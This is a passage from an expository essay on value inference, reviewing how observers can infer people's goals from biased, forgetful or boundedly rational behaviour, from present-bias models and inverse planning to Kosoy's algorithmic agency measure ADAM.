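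But a naive person might set a lock too. In his Ely Lecture, Laibson (2018) considers people who choose commitments because of how past choices turned out, without forecasting their own behaviour. Mara may set the lock because she felt better on mornings after it worked. She also overrides it on seven evenings out of ten, which suggests that she expects to be tempted, but less strongly than she is. Economists call this partial naivety. Since she set the lock every morning, the observer has no evenings without it for comparison and cannot tell how much it helps.

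By treating the halving as a mistake, the model also assumes that Mara's morning preferences are the ones that count.

### An odd desire or a wrong belief

Suppose someone stirs salt into their coffee. They may like salty coffee, or they may like sweet coffee and think the jar contains sugar. Both explanations predict the act equally well, so the observer has to compare how common they are. If one person in a thousand likes salty coffee and one in fifty would confuse the two jars, the mistake is twenty times as probable as the taste. An observer who assumes that everyone's beliefs are accurate can only infer that the person likes salty coffee. The person's next act helps distinguish the two explanations, because someone who wanted sugar will probably pour the coffee away after one sip.

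The ambiguity arises because expected utility multiplies the probability a person assigns to an outcome by how much they value it. If someone values a meal at 10 and is 90 percent sure that the restaurant is open, the meal's expected value is 9. It is also 9 for someone who values the meal at 30 but is only 30 percent sure. Both will walk equally far for it. To separate beliefs from desires, the observer needs to see the person's choices in other situations or know independently what the person believes.

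Some mistaken beliefs concern how the world works, such as how far a car will skid on ice. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going*, estimate these beliefs from behaviour. In the ordinary Boltzmann model, the value Q(s, a) depends on what action a really leads to. They replace this with what the person expects:

Q(s, a) = the average of R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′), with s′ drawn from T(s′ | s, a)

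R is the reward for the step, V is the value of the situation it leads to, γ is an ordinary discount factor, and T is the person's belief about what each action leads to. Behaviour that looks foolish under the real dynamics may be close to optimal under T.

Reddy and colleagues first estimate T from tasks whose goals the observer already knows. One task is not enough, because any behaviour could be explained by a belief that every action leads straight to the goal. Most such explanations fail when a single T has to account for behaviour across several goals. The observer can also assume that the person's beliefs are fairly close to the truth. The observer then uses the estimated T to infer the person's goals in new tasks.

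They tested this on a simulated person in a seven-by-seven grid who was wrong about which way each button would move them. A standard method failed to learn the person's reward function when it assumed accurate beliefs, but learned it accurately when it used T, the estimate of the person's actual beliefs. Another method, which estimated rewards and beliefs together without known goals, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage approach.

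Twelve people also played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. They often crashed, steering as though gravity were weaker than it was, and the belief that best explained their play was that the game ran more slowly than it did. An assistant program used this inferred belief to work out where a player expected each key press to take the craft, then chose the action that would actually take it there. With its help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

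The players' goal was known from the start, so this part of the study tested inference of beliefs, not values. It also cannot show that the players held the belief attributed to them. Someone with slow reactions would also play as if the game were slower, and an assistant that steadied the craft would help them too.

### Faulty memory and limited attention

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model false beliefs as a result of forgetting. Their simulated person reasons correctly from what they remember, but at every step each memory of a crucial object has a probability θ of being lost. The person walks through a T-shaped maze, and an object in a room at the bottom shows which arm at the top holds the reward. With perfect memory, the person glances at the object and goes straight to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4 they look for longer before leaving, and at θ = 0.7 they sometimes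 forget on the way and go back to check. At θ = 1 they skip the room and guess. An observer who assumed perfect memory might conclude from the return trips that the person likes the bottom room.

To estimate θ while the person is still walking, the observer keeps a set of candidate values, each with a collection of simulated memories. After each step, it gives more weight to the candidates whose simulated people would probably have made the same move. Zhu and colleagues tested this method on simulated people with eleven different values of θ. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error fell by 90 percent within 45 steps and was 0.0087 after 100. Partway through one run, the observer could not yet tell a θ of 0.4 from one of 0.6, because the two levels of forgetting often lead to the same actions.

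An assistant trained on these estimates rarely intervened for people with good memories, gave reminders to moderately forgetful ones, and told the most forgetful which way to go, since they would forget a reminder at once. The kind of error matters here because an assistant could not choose between these forms of help from a noise level alone. But the simulated people forgot in exactly the way the observer assumed, and the observer knew the layout of the maze and what the person wanted.

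People also act on incomplete pictures because they cannot attend to everything. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans with only some of the objects on the road in mind. The probability of attending to the set C is proportional to

exp(V(C) − |C| + H(C))

V(C) is how well a plan based on C actually works out, |C| is the number of objects in the set, and H(C) is the driver's bias towards or against certain kinds of object. For instance, a driver from a warm region may tend to overlook ice.

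Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases on a small grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. From 125 drives per driver, they recovered the biases about ice and cones well but those about parked cars less accurately. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that even a driver with a strong bias against noticing one usually notices it, so the bias has little effect on behaviour.

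They then asked whether inverse reinforcement learning could infer an unusual reward that would explain how a driver who overlooks ice behaves. They made this easier by supplying the true rewards for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, leaving only a bonus for driving on ice, the amount of noise and the discount rate to fit. The resulting policy was noisier than the real driver and sometimes missed the goal. It also drove mainly over the first of two ice patches, whereas the real driver crossed both about equally often. Banerjee and colleagues chose this scenario to show that such failures are possible, so it does not indicate how common they are.

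The method also worked in ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads, where the researchers recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from about twelve minutes of driving each. They have not yet tested it on human drivers. As in Zhu and colleagues' maze, the observer knew the reward in advance. An observer who knows the goal can often identify the error, but value inference requires working out the goal as well. Evans and colleagues estimate both together, though only in a small grid with a few restaurants.

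### Predicting behaviour without the bias

The main advantage of an explicit error model is that it gives a reason for each mistake, so it predicts what the person will do when that reason is absent. Suppose someone asks Mara every evening whether she wants to watch another episode the following night. Both options now lie in the future, so if she has the present bias described above, she will choose sleep 84 percent of the time, even though it is eleven at night. If her evening choices are merely noisy, she will still choose at random. If she believes that an episode lasts half an hour when it lasts an hour, a clock beside the screen should change her behaviour on the same evening. The three explanations fit her past choices about equally well, but they lead to different predictions that an assistant could test.

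Present bias and false beliefs call for different help. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) studied simulated agents with two decision systems, based on psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic responses and slower deliberation. Inverse reinforcement learning that assumed a single rational actor could infer the wrong goals and recommend interventions that left the agents worse off. A version adapted to the two systems inferred the goals correctly, and its interventions helped. However, that version had the right model of the agents, which nobody has for people.

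### A list of biases with no end

Such a model includes only the errors that a researcher has thought of and written down. For present bias alone, the researcher must choose between hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting and decide how far the person foresees the bias. *What are biases anyway*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that the number of biases is not the only difficulty, because the things people call biases can be quite different mathematically. Its author found many ways to build simple agents with biases, but none seemed universal. In the models above, present bias changes how the planner weighs outcomes, forgetting changes its evidence, and inattention removes objects from its world model, so modelling one of these teaches a researcher little about how to model the others.

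Modelling more biases also takes more computation. Evans and colleagues checked every combination of values on a grid. With ten values for each bias, twenty biases would give 10²⁰ combinations. Faster algorithms can reduce the work, but each new bias also adds another explanation for the same behaviour, so the observer needs more varied evidence to reach a firm conclusion. Even two biases can be hard to separate, and with non-exponential discounting, even unlimited data may not fully determine the utility function.

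Supporters can reply that the list of biases need not be complete. The noise term absorbs small errors, and a model with the two or three largest biases may still beat one with none. Another response is to learn the biases from data, but *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) reported mixed results and recommended combining learning with some assumptions about known biases.

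A bias on the list may also misdescribe the behaviour. In *Complexity and Time* (2024), Enke, Graeber and Oprea gave people tasks that required calculations similar to those for delayed payments but involved no delay. The hyperbolic pattern appeared almost unchanged. It was stronger in people who were less consistent or less sure of their answers, and it increased when the researchers made the problems more complex. So at least part of what looks like impatience may be difficulty in working out what a later reward is worth. Felso, Jain and Lieder similarly suggest in *Measuring the costs of planning* (2020) that people may neglect distant consequences because looking further ahead takes more effort. If that is Mara's problem, a stronger lock would treat the wrong cause, and an assistant that worked out for her how she would feel the next day might help her more.

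## Modelling people as planners with limited computation

If people neglect distant consequences because looking ahead takes effort, one limit on planning could explain many different mistakes. A chess player who looks only two moves ahead can lose a piece on the third, and someone who thinks only as far as getting out of the house can leave the keys inside. The observer can model a planner who searches sensibly for good options but stops early, instead of modelling each mistake separately.

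People seem to stop planning early. *Approximate planning in spatial search* reviews several studies, including some on the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people stack disks in a given order using as few moves as possible. The further ahead a puzzle requires people to plan, the more moves they waste.

### When it makes sense to stop thinking

Stopping early can be the best thing to do. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed this idea into resource-rational analysis, which builds on Simon's bounded rationality. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) states their criterion. Of all the thinking strategies that a person's brain can carry out, the person should use the one with the highest

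expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and effort spent

Suppose reading a phone tariff takes €2 worth of time. Reading three tariffs saves a shopper €40 on average, reading ten saves €55 and reading thirty saves €60. Subtracting the cost of the reading time leaves €34, €35 and €0. Of these three strategies, the shopper should read ten tariffs, even though they will often miss the cheapest one. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (2020) describes cognitive biases in general as similar trade-offs between how bad an error is and the time needed to avoid it.

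The criterion is useful to an observer because it applies to new tasks. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) points out that deciding what to think about next is a sequential decision problem. The observer can therefore use standard tools to calculate the best strategy for a new task, without fitting a new bias.

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) explains that resource-rational analysis includes a penalty for the effort of thinking in the person's utility function. This helps to predict the choices of the shopper, who wants both to save money and to avoid reading tariffs, but it complicates value inference. An assistant that can read all thirty tariffs without effort should ignore the shopper's penalty for reading and find the cheapest one.

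An observer can also drop the assumption that people stop at the best moment, and estimate from their behaviour when they do stop.

### Planning a little, acting and planning again

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a planner of this kind and introduces Sequential Inverse Plan Search, a method for inferring its goals. One test uses a maze with three coloured gems, some behind locked doors. Each key works only once, so a careless player can put a gem permanently out of reach.

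The simulated player wants one of the gems. Before moving, it draws a random search budget, which is the number of positions it will examine. With the settings that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used in most tests, the average budget is 38 positions. The player then searches forward from where it stands, and the probability that it examines position s next is proportional to

exp(−(c(s) + h(s, g)) / γ)

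Here c(s) is the cost of getting to s, h(s, g) is a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal g, and γ sets how random the search is. The estimate might be the number of squares between s and the gem, ignoring walls and doors. When the budget runs out, the player carries out the plan it has, even if that plan ends far from the gem. Then it draws a new budget and plans again. It also replans if something unexpected happens.

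In this model, errors arise during planning. A Boltzmann chooser may make a mistake at any step, but this player follows its plan exactly until the plan ends, so a few moves can be strong evidence about the plan's goal.

The observer is a program that keeps a sample of hypotheses, called particles. Each particle combines a goal with a partial plan for reaching it. After every move, the program gives more weight to the particles that predicted what happened. If a particle's plan runs out, the program runs the planner again to extend it, so it doesn't need to work out a complete plan for every goal in advance. This saves most of the computation. Occasionally the program discards unlikely particles and copies likely ones. It can also bring back a discarded goal, or revise a plan from the point where the player departed from it.

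### The wasted key

In one trial, the player has a single key, and the blue gem lies behind more than one door. The player walks past the door to the red gem and ignores two more keys at the bottom of the maze. It then uses its only key on the first door on the way to the blue gem, after which it can never reach that gem.

An example with invented numbers shows why this failure still reveals the goal. Suppose only the blue and yellow gems remain as candidates, and they are equally likely. A player who wants the blue gem wastes the key on the first door if the search stops before the second door, which happens 40 percent of the time. A player who wants the yellow gem has no use for the first door and opens it only 2 percent of the time. If the player opens the first door, the probability that they want the blue gem is therefore 0.40/(0.40 + 0.02), or about 95 percent.

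An observer who assumes complete planning with Boltzmann noise reaches the opposite conclusion. Under that assumption, a player who wanted the blue gem might open the door only 0.5 percent of the time, knowing that this puts the gem out of reach. A player who wanted the yellow gem would still open it 2 percent of the time, because the door is only a detour. The probability that the player wants the blue gem therefore falls to 0.005/(0.005 + 0.02), or 20 percent.

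In the trial, Sequential Inverse Plan Search favoured blue when the player turned towards the door, and still did after the key was gone. The Boltzmann observer wrongly favoured red, even after the player had used the key.

Turning back is also informative. In another trial, the player appears to be heading for the yellow gem, then goes back for a key that it needs only for the blue one. Sequential Inverse Plan Search then switched to favouring blue. The Boltzmann observer continued to favour yellow, because random noise makes it fairly likely that a player will undo a step at any time. Eight people's judgments of this trial had a correlation of 0.99 with those of Sequential Inverse Plan Search and 0.80 with those of the Boltzmann observer. Over ten trials, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.51.

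### Accuracy and computing cost

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which calculates a Boltzmann policy for every possible goal in advance. They used the gem maze, a taxi task, a task in which someone spells a word by stacking lettered blocks, and one in which a hacker attacks a set of servers. They also tested a version of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning that was given all the routes beforehand and concentrated its calculations on them. This would be impossible in practice, but it shows what the method could do with enough computation. The table gives the share of correct first guesses halfway through each route and the average computing time per step.

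| Task | Random guessing | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | Same, with routes known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 33% | 56%, 2.55 s | 42%, 0.16 s | 44%, 0.12 s |
| Gem maze | 33% | 74%, 0.86 s | 33%, 154 s | 60%, 7.01 s |
| Lettered blocks | 20% | 84%, 4.15 s | 49%, 63.6 s | 80%, 2.12 s |
| Server attacks | 5% | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

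The two methods ran on different computers, but there is a similar gap in the number of positions they examined. In the gem maze, Sequential Inverse Plan Search examined about 2,100 positions and the other method 250,000.

These results are better evidence about how much computation each method needs than about human error. The rival method did no better than guessing in two tasks because its calculations had not converged. With the routes known in advance, it was still behind in three of the four tasks halfway through the routes but ahead in all four by the three-quarter point. The imperfect routes also came from the same planner that Sequential Inverse Plan Search assumes. The wasted key is better evidence for the error model, because the Boltzmann observer got it wrong even with the routes known in advance.

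The method also needs a short list of possible goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) removes this restriction for the block task. Its program proposes words that would complete what the person has stacked so far, then discards those that would make the person's moves irrational. With only two candidate words in memory at a time, it matched human guesses slightly better than an exact calculation over hundreds of words. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) takes a similar approach for robots that learn from demonstrations, representing each possible goal as a short computer program.

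### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

Planners can make mistakes other than stopping the search early. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extends the planner so that it can temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, plan too short a way ahead, or carry out an action it did not plan.

They compared the model's inferences with those of people who watched the same scenes, 18 for the gem maze and 27 for the lettered blocks. In one block scene, the player stacks "paer". Both people and the full model inferred that the intended word was "pear" as soon as all four letters were in the tower. The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes only in actions, so it rated words like "reap" as more likely, because they take fewer moves to build from "paer". Overall, the full model's correlation with human judgements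 was 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks. The maze version left out goal confusion because the goals were so simple.

The researchers also tested "lesioned" models, each with one kind of mistake removed. In the maze, the model without planning mistakes fitted people's judgements poorly when the player wasted a key, and the model without action mistakes fitted poorly when the player took a few wrong steps. With the blocks, models without goal confusion did worse on misspelled words.

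The Boltzmann model did slightly better than the full model when the maze player took only a few wrong steps. It also did well on planning mistakes in the block task, probably because the player corrected them after one or two moves. So noise can stand in for brief mistakes, but not for lasting or irreversible ones.

Like explicit error models, models of goal confusion require researchers to specify the kind of error people make. Alanqary and colleagues had to specify that people scramble the letters of a word, and another task would need a different kind of confusion. Memory limits also have to be added explicitly. Zhu and colleagues point out that earlier models of limited computation, including those with search budgets, mostly ignored memory.

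### Estimating the budget

Sequential Inverse Plan Search assumes a distribution of search budgets. Jacob and colleagues, whose simulated maze walkers differed in how far ahead they searched, instead estimate it from behaviour, for each person or group. In their latent inference budget model, the probability of an action is

P(a | s) = Σₙ p(n) · πₙ(a | s, R)

where πₙ is the policy of a planner that stops after n steps, p(n) is the probability that the person stops there, and R is the person's reward function. The observer looks for the p and R that together best explain the behaviour. This would take a long time if the observer had to run the planner separately for every budget. But many planning methods improve their answer step by step, so a single run of twenty steps also gives the answers for one to nineteen.

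In the maze, this method recovered the walkers' budgets almost perfectly, whereas the Boltzmann model's β did not differ significantly between a walker who looked one step ahead and one who looked twenty. Jacob and colleagues suggest that their method's remaining prediction errors came from the inferred rewards, even though the observer knew exactly how the walkers searched.

The second test used records of a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener tries to pick it out. A literal speaker calls a purple patch "purple", but a speaker who considers the listener may notice that another patch could also pass for purple and say "blue" instead. The budget here is the number of steps of this reasoning about the listener. The least successful players behaved like literal speakers, while better players were a mixture of both kinds. But the estimated budgets hardly improved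 predictions. The model identified the right colour 84.0 percent of the time when players were grouped by skill, compared with 83.9 percent for a Boltzmann model. When rounds of the game were grouped by difficulty, it did worse than the Boltzmann model, at 82.7 percent against 83.5.

In chess, the budget is the number of positions a search program examines before it moves. The estimated budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. The gain in prediction was again small. With players grouped by rating, the model predicted 44.17 percent of moves, compared with 43.77 percent for a rival model that varied how far the search could depart from the player's first instinct. Both models assumed that the players wanted to win, so the comparison tested only estimates of competence.

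Such estimates could still help an assistant. In MIT News' *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior*, Jacob suggests that a program could offer someone a better option when it detects that they are about to make a mistake.

### Foresight that changes with the situation

The chess estimates suggest that the same person searches more in some situations than in others. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*. They had 65 people trace paths through grids to collect gems without crossing the same point twice. The grids required planning between one and eight gems ahead. People's first attempts tended to match a planner that looked exactly as far ahead as the grid required. A planning depth estimated from easy problems would therefore be too low for hard ones.

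Mara's behaviour does not fit a fixed budet either. When she sets the lock at breakfast, the tiredness she wants to avoid is a day away, but at eleven at night it is about eight hours away. If she always looked equally far ahead, she would be more likely to consider that tiredness at night than in the morning, but she does the opposite. To explain her episodes by limited search, the observer has to assume that she looks less far ahead in the evening, perhaps because she is tired.

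Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, built a model in which how far ahead people plan depends on the situation. To model people crossing a simulated road, they trained four policies that share the same reward but add it up over 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps, with a learned estimate for anything later. A router then weights the policies according to the current situation. They used the same approach in a second task, overtaking on a highway.

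On new episodes, the model predicted 64.7 percent of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8 percent of the drivers'. A standard method with no limit on foresight predicted 54.9 and 62.9 percent. Letting foresight vary within an episode accounted for part of the improvement, since a version that kept it fixed predicted 61.7 and 67.5 percent. A program that copied people without inferring any reward was the most accurate, at 68.9 and 79.4 percent.

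The more realistic planner mainly improved predictions of how people act and had little effect on the inferred rewards. Those rewards had a correlation with the standard method's rewards of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, close to the correlation between two training runs of the same method. Nobody knows the participants' true rewards, so the study cannot show which method inferred them more accurately.

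The inferred depth is also hard to interpret. When a vehicle was near, the model's estimates shifted towards shorter foresight for pedestrians but longer foresight for drivers. The size of the drivers' shift was related to how impulsive they said they were, but was only weakly reproducible across training runs.

### A measure of competence that depends on an algorithm

A computation budget measures competence on a scale from beginner to expert, and a single limit can produce wasted keys, wrong turns and lost chess pieces without a separate model for each. Both features make it closer to the limited-agency account than a list of biases is. But a budget has meaning only for a particular planning algorithm. Budgets of thirty-eight positions in a maze, five gems in a grid and one round of reasoning about a listener measure different things. Kosoy's agency measure scores competence without assuming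 any algorithm.

If the observer assumes the wrong planning algorithm, they will infer the wrong computational budget and may also infer the wrong values. Suppose an experienced chess player recognises a familiar position and finds the best move without searching. An observer who assumes that all good moves come from search will infer a large budget and expect equally good play in unfamiliar positions. If the player then misses a win in one, the observer may conclude that the player did not want to win.

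In *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to choose a path through a tree of treasure chests and varied how much chance affected the outcome. When chance mattered more, people took less time before their first choice. In the models that fitted best, their search depth stayed the same, but they became less sensitive to differences in value, which means that the Boltzmann parameter β fell. An observer who allowed only search depth to vary would have described the change incorrectly, perhaps by inferring from the faster choices that people looked fewer steps ahead.

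People who search equally deeply can also differ in how well they judge a position. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* models board-game players who misjudge positions at random and sometimes overlook features of the board. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* compares two simulated players who differ in both judgement and depth of search. An observer who estimates only a player's computation budget would attribute all these differences to depth of search.

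Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an approximate algorithm can be good enough. They tested Sequential Inverse Plan Search on players whose planning did not match its assumptions. When the assumptions were right, it identified the correct gem 73 percent of the time three-quarters of the way through a route. Accuracy fell to 53 percent for players with an average budget of 8 positions instead of 38, and to 58 percent for Boltzmann players, but rose to 80 percent for perfect players. It was 79 percent for five real people, whose planning method nobody knew. The algorithm did worst on block-stackers who used a cruder way of judging their progress, identifying their word only 43 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent when its assumptions were right.

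This reply is convincing when the possible goals are few and distinct. Identifying which of three gems someone wants is much easier than estimating how much more they value one thing than another. The test also did not check whether the program had the right budget.

More informative tasks can help researchers infer a person's computational budget. If the nearest exit from a maze is also the best one, people who look one step ahead and people who look ten steps ahead will behave alike. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, ranked tasks by how much each is expected to reduce uncertainty about a person's planning horizon and memory. They found that no single task was best for every purpose. The approach is better suited to laboratory experiments, where researchers can choose the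 task, than to everyday behaviour such as Mara's.

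## People as agents of limited agency

Kosoy's approach starts from what a person achieves and works out how hard it would be to achieve as much.

The approach follows from her view, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, that irrationality is a mixture of limited resources, vanishing error terms and noise. The shopper who stops after ten tariffs has limited time and information, and a slip of the hand is noise. Vanishing error terms come from the mathematics of learning. For example, someone new to a city might eat 10 bad dinners in the first 100 days and 100 in the first 10,000. The bad dinners never stop, but their share falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, so a theory about the long run can ignore them.

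Kosoy gives little weight to the long lists of biases in behavioural economics and suspects that much of that research does not replicate. But a real bias that lasts for years is neither random nor vanishing, so her account has to trace it to a shortage of some resource. Mara's evenings would fit that account if she watches television because she is too tired to think about the next day, but less well if she thinks about it and watches anyway.

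Kosoy gives an early example of how limited thought can hide a goal. A patient believes that homeopathy probably works, although a controlled experiment has favoured conventional medicine. Without time to think, the patient does not connect the experiment with the choice of pill and takes the homeopathic one. Given time, the patient realises that the experiment shows which medicine works and takes the conventional pill. The goal of taking the medicine that works explains both choices. It remains the best explanation even if the patient rarely has time to think and so usually takes the homeopathic pill.

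### Doing better than chance

Suppose a student answers 30 of 40 four-choice questions correctly. Someone guessing at random would do as well only about once in 22 billion attempts, so the score is strong evidence that the student was trying to answer correctly. An observer can conclude this without knowing why the other ten answers were wrong.

Kosoy's measure of agency turns this reasoning into a score. For an agent G and a possible utility function U,

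g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)], with π drawn at random from ξ

G* is the policy the agent actually follows, ξ is a probability distribution over policies, and U(π) is the utility if the agent followed π instead. The probability in the formula is the chance that a policy drawn at random from ξ does at least as well as the agent. Each halving of that chance adds one bit to the score. The student scores about 34 bits for the goal of answering correctly, and a perfect paper would score 80.

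A person can therefore show a clear goal without being close to optimal. A club chess player loses to any strong program, yet plays far better than someone who chooses legal moves at random. The Boltzmann model also allows imperfect play, but it assumes each move's probability depends on its value in a particular way. The agency score compares only overall results, so ten mistakes count the same whether they are unrelated slips or come from one misunderstanding.

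### Charging for complicated goals

To keep "do exactly what Mara did" from winning every time, Kosoy's formula for inferring the utility function penalises complexity:

P(U | G) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)]

K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. After taking logarithms, the best candidate is the goal with the highest g(G | U) − K(U). A goal that takes ten more bits to describe than another must have a g more than ten bits higher to rank above it.

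*Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022) illustrates the penalty with someone who picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket. "Pick red things" is a more natural explanation than a goal that lists the four items in order.

As an invented example of the penalty, suppose there are always sixteen items to choose from, eight of them red. The goal of picking the exact items on a list gains four bits from each matching pick, but adding an item to the list also adds four bits to the goal's description, so its net score never rises above zero. The goal "pick red things" gains one bit from each red pick, and its description stays the same length. If defining "red" takes 20 bits, this goal breaks even after 20 red picks and is 80 bits ahead after 100, so four picks would be too few to establish it.

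### Scoring Mara's twenty choices

We can compute a simplified version of the score just by counting. Let a policy's utility be the number of Mara's choices that match a goal, and let a random policy toss a fair coin for each choice. As before, setting the lock counts as choosing sleep.

| Choices counted | Possible goal | Matches | Random policies that do as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenings | Television | 7 of 10 | 17.2% | 2.54 bits |
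| Evenings | Sleep | 3 of 10 | 94.5% | 0.08 bits |
| All | Television | 7 of 20 | 94.2% | 0.09 bits |
| All | Sleep | 13 of 20 | 13.2% | 2.93 bits |
| All | Lock in the morning, watch at night | 17 of 20 | 0.13% | 9.60 bits |

If television and sleep are equally complex goals, the evenings alone favour television by odds of 5.5 to 1, but all twenty choices favour sleep by about 7 to 1. Under the noise account, adding the mornings also shifts the inference from television to sleep. Kosoy's definition at least settles which data to use, because it applies to a person's whole policy, and Mara's evenings are only part of hers.

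But a third goal, "lock in the morning, watch at night", fits the whole record better. It scores 6.67 bits more than sleep, so the observer should prefer it unless its description is more than 6.67 bits longer. That is less than a computer normally uses to store one letter. Whether the description is that much longer depends on the language the observer uses to write the goals. Mentioning two actions and two times of day takes some space, but so does explaining that a lock on a television is a way of getting sleep.

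An observer who selects this goal has treated the conflict between Mara's morning and evening choices as something she wants. An assistant that pursued the goal better than she does would set the lock every morning and override it every night, including the three nights when she would have gone to bed.

The penalty does stop the observer from going further and copying Mara exactly. The goal of doing exactly what she did matches all twenty choices and scores 20 bits, 10.40 more than "lock in the morning, watch at night". But 1,351 of the roughly one million possible policies match that simpler goal at least as well as Mara does, and specifying hers among these takes another 10.40 bits, so the added penalty cancels the higher score.

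### Replacing coin tosses with short programs

Comparing behaviour with coin tosses makes the arithmetic easy, but it is a poor way to measure agency because any regular behaviour scores well. A broken traffic light that stays red through twenty scheduled changes would score 20 bits for the goal "stay red".

They also weaken the protection against copying. A finite program can describe a person's brain, so the description of the goal "do exactly what this brain would do" eventually stops growing. The goal's score against coin tosses keeps rising with every act, so after enough acts it would beat all the other goals.

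Kosoy's proposal instead draws random policies from a simplicity prior, which gives a program of length n a probability of roughly 2^(−n). If a short program can do as well as the agent, the agent's score is therefore low. The program "stay red" is very short, so the traffic light scores almost nothing. A copy of the brain can score about as many bits as its description takes, but the penalty cancels them.

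This changes Mara's result too. "Always set the lock and always watch" is a short program that achieves the third goal perfectly. The program's length limits the goal's score, and the goal takes about as many bits to describe as the program does. The same is true of "always choose sleep" and "always watch television" for the other two goals. In the full proposal, none of the three goals would score clearly higher than the others, and Mara's twenty choices would be hardly any evidence of agency.

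Under this measure, a person shows a goal only by doing something harder to specify than the goal itself. Suppose Mara worked out that afternoon coffee kept her awake, arranged her trips to be home by ten and found a quieter room when her neighbours had building work done. "Be well rested" would still be a short description, but no short program could handle all those obstacles as well as she did. These acts would be much better evidence that she values sleep than another ten mornings with the lock.

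### Goal-directed intelligence and ADAM

Kosoy tried to express this idea in a 2020 definition of goal-directed intelligence. Defining a goal-directed policy as one that is best for some goal and some beliefs would include every policy, because the goal could simply reward following that policy. Requiring the goal and beliefs to be simple does not obviously help, because "the best policy for this goal and these beliefs" describes the policy and is barely longer than the descriptions of the goal and beliefs. Kosoy concluded that a goal-directed policy must also do something difficult.

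In her definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ (the agent's initial beliefs about its environment) such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + g

C measures complexity, and D measures how far the agent's prior is from a standard prior ζ₀ that favours simple environments. Any policy that does as well as the agent's must therefore be more complex than the goal and beliefs together, by at least g. If no finite machine can run a policy that does as well, g is infinite and Kosoy calls the agent perfectly goal-directed.

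C includes a program's running time and memory use as well as its length. Suppose a puzzle has 2⁶⁰ possible answers. A short program could try them all, but C includes the logarithm of its running time, which adds about 60 bits if the observer weights time and length equally. Storing the answer in the program would also add about 60 bits. Someone who solves the puzzle can therefore score up to about 60 bits, even though the puzzle is easy to describe. C can also include the computation used to prepare the policy, much as one might count a chess player's years of training.

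Kosoy later realised that the definition still works without these charges. If the agent's prior covers every environment that a computer could simulate, no program can compute the best policy, so there is hard work left even for a machine with unlimited time. She built her 2023 measure, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure or ADAM, on this version:

g(π) = sup over U and M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)]

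The minimum is over every policy π′ whose expected utility is at least that of π. M is a universal Turing machine, in effect a programming language. It determines the agent's prior, which assigns higher probability to environments with short programs in that language. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest description of the goal U and the language M together. The supremum (sup) is the highest value that any choice of U and M can reach or approach.

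ADAM is closely related to the comparison with random policies. If the shortest program that does as well as the agent has length n, a random program does as well with probability at least about 2^(−n), so the score based on chance is never much higher than the score based on length. Kosoy slightly prefers the score based on length, but does not know whether the two always agree up to a constant.

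ADAM gives an infinite score to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. Computable policies can score arbitrarily high, but none can score much more than the length of its own description. Kosoy therefore interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to agency.

An earlier measure of intelligence, by Shane Legg and Hutter, takes the agent's reward as given, so we cannot use it to infer what the agent wants. It can also change drastically with the choice of programming language. Changing the language shifts ADAM by at most a constant that does not depend on the policy. This bound is reassuring for an agent that scores thousands of bits, but the constant could easily exceed the 6.67 bits that decide between Mara's goals.

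### What the complexity penalty removes

The penalty is meant to remove mistakes and leave values. Soto suggests that it should, because a utility function that includes a person's shortcomings and biases should be more complex than one that contains only their values. This is plausible for a jumble of unrelated mistakes, since each would need its own clause in the description of the goal, but less so for a bias with a compact description, such as present bias, which needs only one extra number in Mara's model.

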